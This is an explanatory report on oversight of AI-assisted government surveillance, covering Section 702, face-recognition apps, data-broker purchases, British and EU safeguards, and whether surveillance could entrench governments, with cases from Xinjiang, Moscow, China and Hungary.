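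*Inspectors general* work inside a department, where they can demand records and interview staff. They report to both Congress and the department's head, but cannot order changes. The president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025.

Britain relies on both *independent commissioners*, who inspect agencies and have permanent access to their files, and *tribunals*, which hear complaints from people who suspect that an agency has watched them.

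### Face recognition on immigration agents' phones

American immigration enforcement is easier to study than intelligence work because agents act in public, where people film them. Since 2025, agents of ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a person's face or fingers, and the app returns a name and other personal details, according to the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law (2026). Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used it on American protesters as well as on people they suspected of being in the country illegally.

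A database of this size makes false matches more likely. If software wrongly matches a share *f* of unrelated pairs of photographs, and a search covers *N* photographs, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose the software makes one false match per billion comparisons, which is a hypothetical rate. A search against a British watchlist of 18,000 faces would then have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of producing a false match. The chance would be 18% against 200 million photographs and 70% against 1.2 billion.

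Agents therefore need to check a match against something else. CBP, which developed the app, looks at identity documents when there is a problem with a match, according to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025). ICE seems to give the app more weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his staff that a match was "definitive" and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. 404 Media reported that agents in an Oregon case scanned one woman twice and got two different names.

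A match also opens other records. The coalition letter describes a "Super Query" that searches data on people, vehicles, aircraft, addresses and phones. ICE has given the software company Palantir $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS, one of a series of related purchases listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows agents a map of people they could deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the health department, so data that people gave to get medical care can lead agents to their homes.

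Three kinds of check have brought parts of this system to light:

- *Inventories.* Federal agencies must publish lists of their AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security's list of January 2026 named the Japanese company NEC as the app's supplier. It also showed that ICE was already using the app while still working on its impact assessment, which federal guidance says should come first.
- *Lawsuits.* Illinois and Chicago sued the department over the app and alleged that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. A lawsuit in Maine alleges that agents used it to intimidate people filming arrests. Other accounts, which Biometric Update summarised in June 2026, describe agents in Chicago scanning minors and not asking for consent.
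- *Inspectors.* The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that ICE did not monitor which outside apps staff installed on their work phones, as Biometric Update recounts. That audit predates Mobile Fortify. In 2025 the department also cut most of the staff of its civil rights office, which had handled complaints from the public.

The inventory and the court testimony are the strongest evidence because they came from the agencies themselves. The lawsuits' claims about motive are still allegations. As of June 2026, the department had not published its policy for the app, although members of Congress had asked for it. Outsiders cannot calculate how often the app is wrong without a sample of scans and a record of each person's actual identity, both of which an inspector general could demand.

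### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the secret court each year to approve their rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data they collect. If the court agrees, they can order phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of any foreigner abroad who fits the rules. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

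Agencies also collect the messages Americans send to targets, and may then search for those Americans by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The FBI can search the communications of only about 3% of targets, or some 10,600 people, including their exchanges with other people.

Congress pays attention to these searches because of past abuses. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that searches included Section 702 data only if agents chose to include it, rather than automatically. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made this change permanent. It also required agents to give a written reason and get prior approval for each search for an American, and required the Justice Department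 to audit every such search.

Figures in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, show how far the searches fell:

| Year | American identifiers the FBI searched for | Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Not available |
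| 2023 | 57,094 | Not available |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 227 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 839 |

The Justice Department found that 98.66% of the searches in the first year under the new law followed the rules. At that rate, about 100 of the searches in 2025 would have broken them. This is better evidence than most audits of plate readers provide, because lawyers outside the FBI read the reason for every logged search. The board's staff worry that the rules now discourage agents from making proper searches, and the Justice Department has heard that some agents read through the data by hand instead. The staff do not explain why sensitive searches nearly quadrupled.

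The audits could cover only searches that the software recorded. From 2014, agents using an FBI system could open the results of one search and filter them by picking a person from a list of everyone who had communicated with the target. Agents did not have to give a reason, and the system did not log their choices, so nobody can now count how often they did this. Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use was a new search. The FBI switched the filter off and later restored it with the normal prompts and records.

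The board's staff consider the risk to privacy minimal because the filter almost always showed a subset of messages that the agent had already retrieved. The Brennan Center argues that the official count for 2024 is incomplete and the compliance rate unreliable. The staff are right that the filter gave agents little they could not already open. But the rules exist to control when an agent singles out an American, and picking a name from the list does that, so the Brennan Center has the better argument on this point. The reviewers found no sign that agents had used the filter improperly.

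In March 2026 the court reportedly found that the FBI was using another such filter, and that the NSA and the CIA had similar ones. The court ordered the agencies to re-engineer them, according to The American Prospect (2026). The opinion was still secret in early December 2026.

AI analysis will probably make this harder to settle. The rules apply when someone enters a term that identifies an American. An analyst could instead ask a language model to summarise everything a foreign target discussed last month, and the summary could describe an American nobody had searched for.

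### Congress lets the law expire

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House rejected a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted, and Congress extended the law only to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier criminal penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The House and Senate could not agree on reforms, so the next day they extended the law again, by 45 days.

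The main dispute was over whether agencies should have to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. A group of members of Congress from both parties wanted this requirement, while the government warned that it would slow urgent investigations. A compromise without a warrant seemed possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the programme then refused to renew it under him, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June.

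Collection under Section 702 continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and the FISA court had approved a year of surveillance in March. The Brennan Center calculates that the last day of that approval is 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target.

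Expiry dates have been one of Congress's best means of controlling this programme, because intelligence agencies have to return every few years and accept new conditions. The rule that keeps old orders in force weakened that control in 2026 by giving the agencies nine months in which the lapse had little effect on them. Supporters want to use that time to renew the programme. Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued for acting before the new Congress sits, since it would pass a "very different" law. Wyden, who opposes this, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so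 close to real reform. In mid-November the question was still unresolved.

### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is meant to have five members, no more than three from one party, and needs three to act. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. When the board published its Section 702 report in April 2026, Beth Williams, a Republican, was its only member. The report notes that no quorum voted on it.

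The staff still received classified briefings, persuaded the agencies to declassify some material and gave Congress a secret version of the report, but they could not set the board's position. In 2023 the board had voted three to two, with Williams in the minority, to recommend requiring the secret court's approval for searches for Americans. The 2026 report covers only how the programme had changed since then, and nobody from the old majority was left to argue that the new safeguards were not enough.

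### Buying location data

An agency that needs a warrant to demand a person's location from a phone company may be able to buy it from a data broker. Brokers usually get the data in one of two ways. The maker of a weather app or a game may include a broker's software, which sends the broker the phone's location. Or the app may auction its advertising space and send each bidder the phone's advertising ID, often with its location. A company can join the auction just to collect the data.

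The records list a number instead of a name, but this gives little protection. The place where a phone spends most nights is usually its owner's home, and a property register or another database can supply the name. AI can do this for millions of phones at once.

*Chatrie* and *Carpenter* both concerned data that the government had compelled a company to produce. Agencies argue that they need no warrant to buy data that any private buyer could get, and Just Security notes that such purchases may escape the Fourth Amendment. The argument is weakest when people did not knowingly offer data about their movements for sale, as in *Chatrie*. A federal statute forbids phone and internet companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop a broker from selling data it got from an app.

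In September 2023, the Homeland Security inspector general reported that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had all bought phone location data without following their own privacy rules, and that one CBP employee had used the data to track colleagues. ICE stopped buying such data for a time, but 404 Media reported that in 2025 it bought access to a tool that covers hundreds of millions of phones. The NSA has also bought Americans' internet records, as it admitted in a letter that Senator Wyden published in January 2024.

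In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying information they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it. A new version is part of Senate Bill 4082, which has supporters in both parties (Lopez, 2026, *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*). Without this ban, agencies could still buy some of the information covered by a stricter warrant rule for Section 702.

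### Britain's commissioner and tribunal

Britain's intelligence agencies need two approvals for most kinds of intrusive surveillance. A minister signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the commissioner can review it up to three working days later. The judicial commissioners belong to the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors also visit the agencies and read their files. If they find a serious error, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell the person affected when that is in the public interest.

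In Britain, an intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep a large dataset, whether bought or obtained another way, if most of the people in it are of no interest to the agency. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly so that agencies could train AI on it. The agencies now decide whether many of their datasets qualify for this procedure, within limits that a commissioner has approved. These rules do not apply to the police or to immigration officers.

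Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving it first. The groups that lost in *Clapper* could have had their case heard there. The tribunal can look at secret files, cancel warrants and award compensation. Much of the hearing may take place without the complainant, and if she loses, the tribunal does not tell her whether anyone was watching her.

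The tribunal has ruled against the state several times. In 2023 it found that the security service MI5 had broken the law for years by keeping data it should have deleted. In December 2024 it found that police had unlawfully spied on two journalists in Northern Ireland to identify a source. But the tribunal depends on what the agencies tell it. In 2025 MI5 apologised for giving the High Court and the tribunal false evidence about an informant. A BBC reporter had exposed the falsehood using notes and a recording of his conversations with MI5.

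Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can also see secret material, but the prime minister controls when its reports are published and may remove passages from them. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and the public saw it in July 2020, after an election.

### The EU's exemption for national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that a government uses only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. An intelligence agency may therefore use live facial recognition in ways that the Act prohibits for police. If police later use the same system for an ordinary investigation, the Act applies to that use.

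Immigration authorities do not get this exemption. The Act treats many of their AI systems as high-risk, with duties that begin in December 2027, although the authorities register these systems in a non-public part of the EU database. In Europe, Mobile Fortify would face more legal limits than the same software used by an intelligence agency.

Intelligence agencies still have to obey national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required safeguards at every stage of bulk interception, including approval by an independent body at the start and review afterwards. But each country chooses that body and decides how much it publishes.

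### When the supplier sets the limit

Companies can also limit surveillance through their contracts. In July 2025, Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, now called the Department of War. Its terms excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the department demanded that its AI suppliers allow "all lawful purposes". It said that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, that such surveillance was already illegal, and that a company should not decide how the military used its tools.

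Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law had not kept up. Agencies could already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The company refused to change its terms. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label.

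The case for such limits is strongest where the law has a gap. A supplier can object before any harm is done, and does not need to prove that an agency has watched it. Google, for example, insisted on warrants for location data before any court required them, and objected to 3,000 warrants as too broad even though judges had signed them. According to Lopez, police did not pursue 2,500 of those requests, which suggests that many were not very important. The phrase "lawful purposes" can also obscure what an agency does, because its own lawyers decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a secret reading of the law, which an appeals court rejected in 2015, two years after Snowden made it public.

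The first objection to relying on companies to limit surveillance is accountability. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can refuse to support surveillance can also refuse to support a legitimate operation, or use its position to bargain for something else. Companies also change their terms when their interests change, and Google had collected the location data in the first place. An agency can also switch to another supplier or run a downloadable model on its own computers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's decision, though after criticism it added a ban on the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

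Contract limits are also hard to enforce on classified networks, where a supplier may be unable to see what analysts ask its model to do. It then has to rely on the model to refuse prohibited requests or on the agency's assurances. If the supplier discovers a breach, it can end the contract, but secrecy rules may prevent it from telling anyone why.

The objection about accountability is strongest when a legislature has debated a practice and allowed it. Congress has never voted to let agencies assemble files on Americans from purchased data, so a supplier that refuses to help is not overriding a decision by elected representatives. Still, company limits give the public little security, because one company can drop its limit and another may never have adopted one. Congress could write a ban on this practice into federal purchasing rules, binding every supplier and the agency itself, and give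 an inspector general access to the logs.

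## Judging whether surveillance could entrench a government

An agency can comply with its warrants, policies and audits and still serve a government that intends to stay in office permanently. State control is entrenched when those in power can use surveillance to prevent their own removal or correction. Some researchers think AI makes this much easier. Critics respond that rulers have always found ways to watch people, and that governments usually fall for other reasons.

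### The argument in five steps

1. *Repression needs people.* A government that wants to silence its opponents needs staff to watch them, officers to arrest them and clerks to keep the files. Any of these people can refuse, leak or work slowly.
2. *AI analysis replaces many of them.* One person with an index can search footage that a team would have needed years to watch.
3. *The government can find opponents earlier.* It can look for people who meet or travel as past protesters did, before any crowd gathers.
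4. *It can watch the people who might stop it.* Judges, journalists and legislators appear in the same records as everyone else.
5. *The records outlast the government that collected them.* A careful administration may build a database that a ruthless one inherits.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, but that advanced AI could let a small group, or one person, seize power without them, even in an established democracy. Most of the report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, weapons design or hacking, which are far more capable than systems that search video. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group...*, lists a route more relevant to police cameras, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

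*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) supports the second and third steps. It argues that AI did not create authoritarian practices but greatly reduces the labour surveillance requires, and that prediction allows "anticipatory repression". It adds that such practices also spread in countries with no authoritarian history. Some evidence for the fourth step predates current AI systems. A 2022 United Nations report on spyware listed cabinet ministers, diplomats, judges, lawyers and union leaders among the targets.

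Dutch officials recorded residents' religion in population registers for ordinary administration, and after 1940 the German occupiers used those registers to find Jews.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states had usually softened when a less committed leader took over, and that technology for detecting hidden doubters could prevent this, helping such regimes last longer. The main targets of this surveillance would then be members of the ruling party.

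The formula for audit samples also shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a search for political opponents needs the help of *n* people, and each would refuse or leak with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal or leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 5%, that chance is 92% for a search that needs 50 people and about 10% for one that needs two. In practice, people also copy each other's courage or fear, and a government picks its staff. Staff selection strengthens the argument, because two loyal people are easier to find than 50.

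### Xinjiang: records that mark people out

The most extreme known deployment is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the government placed 13 million Turkic Muslims under heightened repression. Police there use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app officials use to access it. The app collects personal information, lets officials report suspicious behaviour, and sends them to investigate people the platform has flagged.

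The records include blood type, height, electricity use and parcel deliveries. Checkpoints restrict where people can go. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the app singled out 36 "person types" for attention. In an interview about the app, Human Rights Watch said that officials commonly detained people for lawful acts such as buying a new SIM card or growing a beard, and that the camps held up to a million people.

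This is strong evidence of what the authorities wanted to know, because it comes from their own software, but it doesn't show how many detentions began with an alert. Xinjiang also fits the second step badly, because the government hired people as well as buying machines. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertised security jobs in the region in about a year from mid-2016. The platform flagged people for a very large security force to question.

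Police in democracies combine records in similar ways, as Hesse's police and American immigration agents do, but the authorities in Xinjiang can also hold people in camps without charge or trial. The case therefore shows how much harm a combined database can do once courts no longer review the detentions that follow its alerts. It doesn't show that the database causes courts to lose that power.

### Moscow: one man with a cardboard figure

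In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist whom prosecutors had charged over peaceful protests. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the city had by then put live facial recognition on more than 3,000 street cameras and extended it to the underground. Police found pictures of his protest on a public Telegram channel. By his account, they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected recordings from the stations he had passed through, and a few days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280 at the time) for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

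In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the Strasbourg court held that Russia had violated the right to private life and freedom of expression of a protester whom police had identified with facial recognition. It found that identifying protesters this way could deter others from protesting, and it required detailed rules and strong safeguards for the technology, above all when police use it live. Cocito (2024) points out that the court did not rule that facial recognition itself is incompatible with fundamental rights. A state with detailed enough rules could presumably use it on some protesters.

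The ruling had little practical force, because Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, ten months earlier. The case shows that police will use an expensive network on a harmless protest by one person, because each extra search costs them almost nothing. It cannot show how many people then stayed at home, or whether the cameras helped the government survive. Glukhin was fined under an existing law. Without such a law, police could still have used facial recognition to find him, but would have had no grounds to fine him.

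### Chinese police purchases and later unrest

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* matches 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. Those records contained 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition firms.

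They first asked whether local police buy AI after unrest. In simplified form, their model for a prefecture (a unit below the province) is

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected all of China at once. The controls include local income, population and government revenue. The estimate of β was about 0.20, so a rise in unrest of one standard deviation preceded a rise in purchases of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the study's raw figures, about 18 more episodes of unrest in one quarter preceded roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. The averages were between two and three episodes and 1.7 contracts, so 18 more episodes is a large outbreak. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

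Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. So the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

Testing whether the purchases worked is harder, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. The researchers found that weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so wealth or modern administration probably does not explain the result. Agencies that had bought more AI also hired fewer police afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is the most direct evidence for the second step of the argument.

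The suppliers also benefited. Two years after a first contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced nearly 49% more software products, including commercial ones, and such firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys tools for repression therefore helps fund newer versions that other countries can buy.

The study has two main weaknesses. First, it counts only unrest reported in the news, and police with better control of a city might also keep protests out of the news, although the counts closely matched those of Radio Free Asia. Second, weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the method relies on the timing of unrest elsewhere. The researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measured protests under a party that faces no competitive national elections, so their results provide little evidence on whether cameras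 would help a government win an election or ignore a defeat.

### Protest and cameras where governments face elections

Hungary's case bears more directly on whether surveillance could entrench a government. In March 2025 its parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate, according to Liberties' *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. The amendments let authorities ban gatherings that they said promoted homosexuality, treat attendance as a petty offence, and collect the fines as taxes. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) says that people had no effective remedy against these measures. The amendments also let police use facial recognition for every petty offence, not only those punishable by jail.

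Police banned that year's Budapest Pride march, but a record 200,000 to 300,000 people marched, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. Observers saw facial recognition vans at the march and at the Pride event in Pécs, and the authorities began criminal proceedings against organisers. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* called the Budapest march the country's biggest anti-government demonstration in years. Police later announced that they would not fine the marchers. JURIST's *Rights organization calls on Hungary to repeal anti-LGBTQ law* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party lost the general election in a landslide on 12 April 2026.

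In Hungary, the threat of identification did not stop people from marching or keep the government in power. But the capital's mayor protected the march, and so did its size, which protects a crowd less when software identifies people. Suppose an officer needs two hours to identify one marcher by hand. Identifying 200,000 people would take 400,000 hours, a year's work for 200 officers. If software proposes each name and an officer spends three minutes checking it, five officers could finish in a year. Hungary never tried this, so its experience does not show what would happen if a government did.

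Police surveillance of a protest at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, has led to a public interest case before the High Court. The tools include facial recognition and smart glasses, and India has no law specifically on facial recognition, according to Kava and Karunakaran in *Explained*. McConvey (2026), in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*, reports that Delhi's police now plan riot vans with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras. Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, describe the national government using surveillance and AI against waves of student protests. An elected government can evidently build such a system before its legislature has written rules for it. These reports offer no evidence on whether the system affects elections.

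The evidence from France is thinner. *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026), an opinion article, describes spyware on organisers' phones, the removal of apps, and cameras with software that scans crowds for violence. These tools could weaken a protest movement, but they are not evidence of a plan to keep President Emmanuel Macron in office, because he cannot stand again in 2027.

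Surveillance may also change politics even when no one is arrested. For a study published with a UN report in April 2026, the special rapporteur Gina Romero and two British academics took testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. They found serious deterrent effects under both democratic and authoritarian governments, even where people only suspected surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* recounts that groups softened their demonstrations and removed critical words from reports to donors. The witnesses had all been targets of surveillance, so the study describes how the harm happens but cannot measure how common it is.

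### The case against the entrenchment argument

Authoritarian governments can entrench themselves without AI. The Soviet Union lasted about 70 years, and one family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Both governments kept control through informants, travel bans, censorship and fear. A country's neighbours, army and economy may affect whether its government lasts far more than its surveillance cameras do.

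Extensive surveillance is also not enough to make people obey. In 1989 the East German secret police had a large network of informants and about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 residents. The state still collapsed within months, because the Soviet Union would not send troops and the government did not dare to use its own.

Democracies also keep correcting their agencies. Hundreds of American local governments have dropped plate readers. Judges ruled against Baltimore's planes, South Wales Police's facial recognition and Hesse's data analysis, and the police did not simply ignore the court in any of these cases. The same software can help the public check the police, as the New York study of undocumented stops showed. Anyone who predicts entrenchment has to explain why these checks would stop working.

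The usual answer is correct that these corrections depend on an executive that obeys judges and counts votes honestly. But this makes the breakdown of courts and elections the main danger, with AI helping whoever causes it. How much AI helps depends on what limits a would-be autocrat. If he mostly lacks information about his opponents, AI analysis helps a great deal. If he mostly lacks loyal people to arrest them, it helps less until machines can do that work too, which is the future Davidson and colleagues worry about.

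On present evidence, AI helps existing authoritarian governments suppress unrest with fewer police, but no study shows that it has turned a democracy into an entrenched regime. Legislatures still have good reason to build controls early, because they can easily refuse a system at that stage and may no longer be able to act if they wait for proof of entrenchment.

### Four checks for an overseer

*Can a body outside the agency switch the system off?* A vote to end a contract is not enough if the agency keeps the data, has a second supplier or can search a neighbouring jurisdiction's cameras. The overseer should find out who can cancel the logins, who can order the data deleted and who would verify the deletion. A system that stops unless elected members renew it is safer. The expiry rule also has to cover existing permissions, since surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law had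 lapsed.

*Who holds the logs?* Keeping a copy outside the agency protects the logs from a police chief, but if the government might entrench itself, the copy must also be safe from the head of government. It should go to someone neither of them can dismiss, such as a court or an auditor appointed by the legislature.

*How many people must agree to a search of political opponents?* With most license plate readers, one officer can run such a search alone. Adding approvers helps less than choosing independent ones. By the formula above, three approvers from the chief's staff, each with a 5% chance of refusing an improper request, would stop it about 14% of the time. Three outsiders, each with a 50% chance of refusing, would stop it about 88% of the time.

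The kind of search should trigger such a rule, because a list of politicians and journalists to protect would itself be a list of possible targets. Software can hold any request that covers a party office, a place of worship, or the time and place of a demonstration, or that would name more than, say, 20 people, until the outside approvers agree. A search for a single critic under a false case number would still get through, so auditors would have to look for such searches.

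*Would the controls survive a hostile executive?* For each control, the overseer should ask who could remove it, how quickly, and whether the public would notice. A government can disable some controls without repealing them, as President Trump did to the American privacy oversight board by dismissing three of its members. Deletion is the hardest control to undo, because a new government can start collecting again but cannot search records that no longer exist.

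Buying AI from several companies is a less certain safeguard. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments obtain AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that no single company can build in a hidden loyalty. But a government with several suppliers can more easily replace one that refuses to help with domestic surveillance.

### Budapest and Moscow compared

Hungary is hard to classify as a democracy because the European Parliament called it an "electoral autocracy" in 2022. But unlike Russian voters, Hungarians could still remove their government, so comparing the two countries' deployments is useful.

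| Check | Budapest, 2025–2026 | Moscow, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outside body switch it off? | The Supreme Court upheld the Pride bans; voters later replaced the government | Russian courts upheld the conviction; the Strasbourg ruling came after Russia had left |
| Who holds the records of searches? | A forensic institute, separate from the police, runs the searches | The police, whom the law did not require to record their use of the technology |
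| How many must agree to identify protesters? | The police and the institute, and any petty offence is a sufficient ground | The police alone |
| Would the controls survive a hostile executive? | No. Parliament removed the main limit within 24 hours | The executive had left almost none to remove |

Hungary's seemingly reasonable safeguard could not protect marchers once parliament had made attending a march an offence. EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* describes a system in which designated bodies request a comparison of still images. An institute checks whether each request is lawful, so it cannot refuse a request to identify people who attended a banned march. The amendments left the cameras and the institute in place and changed only the permitted reasons for a request.

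Outside bodies did not act in time either. The Supreme Court refused to test the law against the European Convention on Human Rights or to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the European Parliament's *Hungary's Pride ban*. More than 40 organisations asked the European Commission to investigate a breach of the AI Act. The EU's court did rule against an earlier anti-LGBTQ law on which the Pride bans were based, but about five years after the Commission opened that case.

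The missing records also affected the trial in Moscow. Glukhin could not prove directly that police had used facial recognition, because they had no duty to document it. The Strasbourg judges accepted that police had used it, partly because nothing else explained how quickly officers had found him. A defendant in a Russian court could not count on judges making the same inference.

An overseer applying the four checks in Hungary in early 2025 would have found warning signs on three of them, yet the government fell a year later. The checks measure whether anyone could stop a government from turning the system on its opponents, but they cannot predict whether it will do so or whether that would be enough to keep it in power.

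The new government has also inherited the facial recognition power. Two months after the election, the provisions that police could use against Pride marchers were still in force, although police had allowed that year's march to go ahead, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő jogszabályok visszavonását* (2026). In October, MPs voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from an Orbán-era law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). The facial recognition power rests on separate acts, so ending the ban on a march does not by itself restore the old limit on scanning faces. It also does not delete any images of the 2025 marchers that the authorities kept, which a later government could search for its own reasons.
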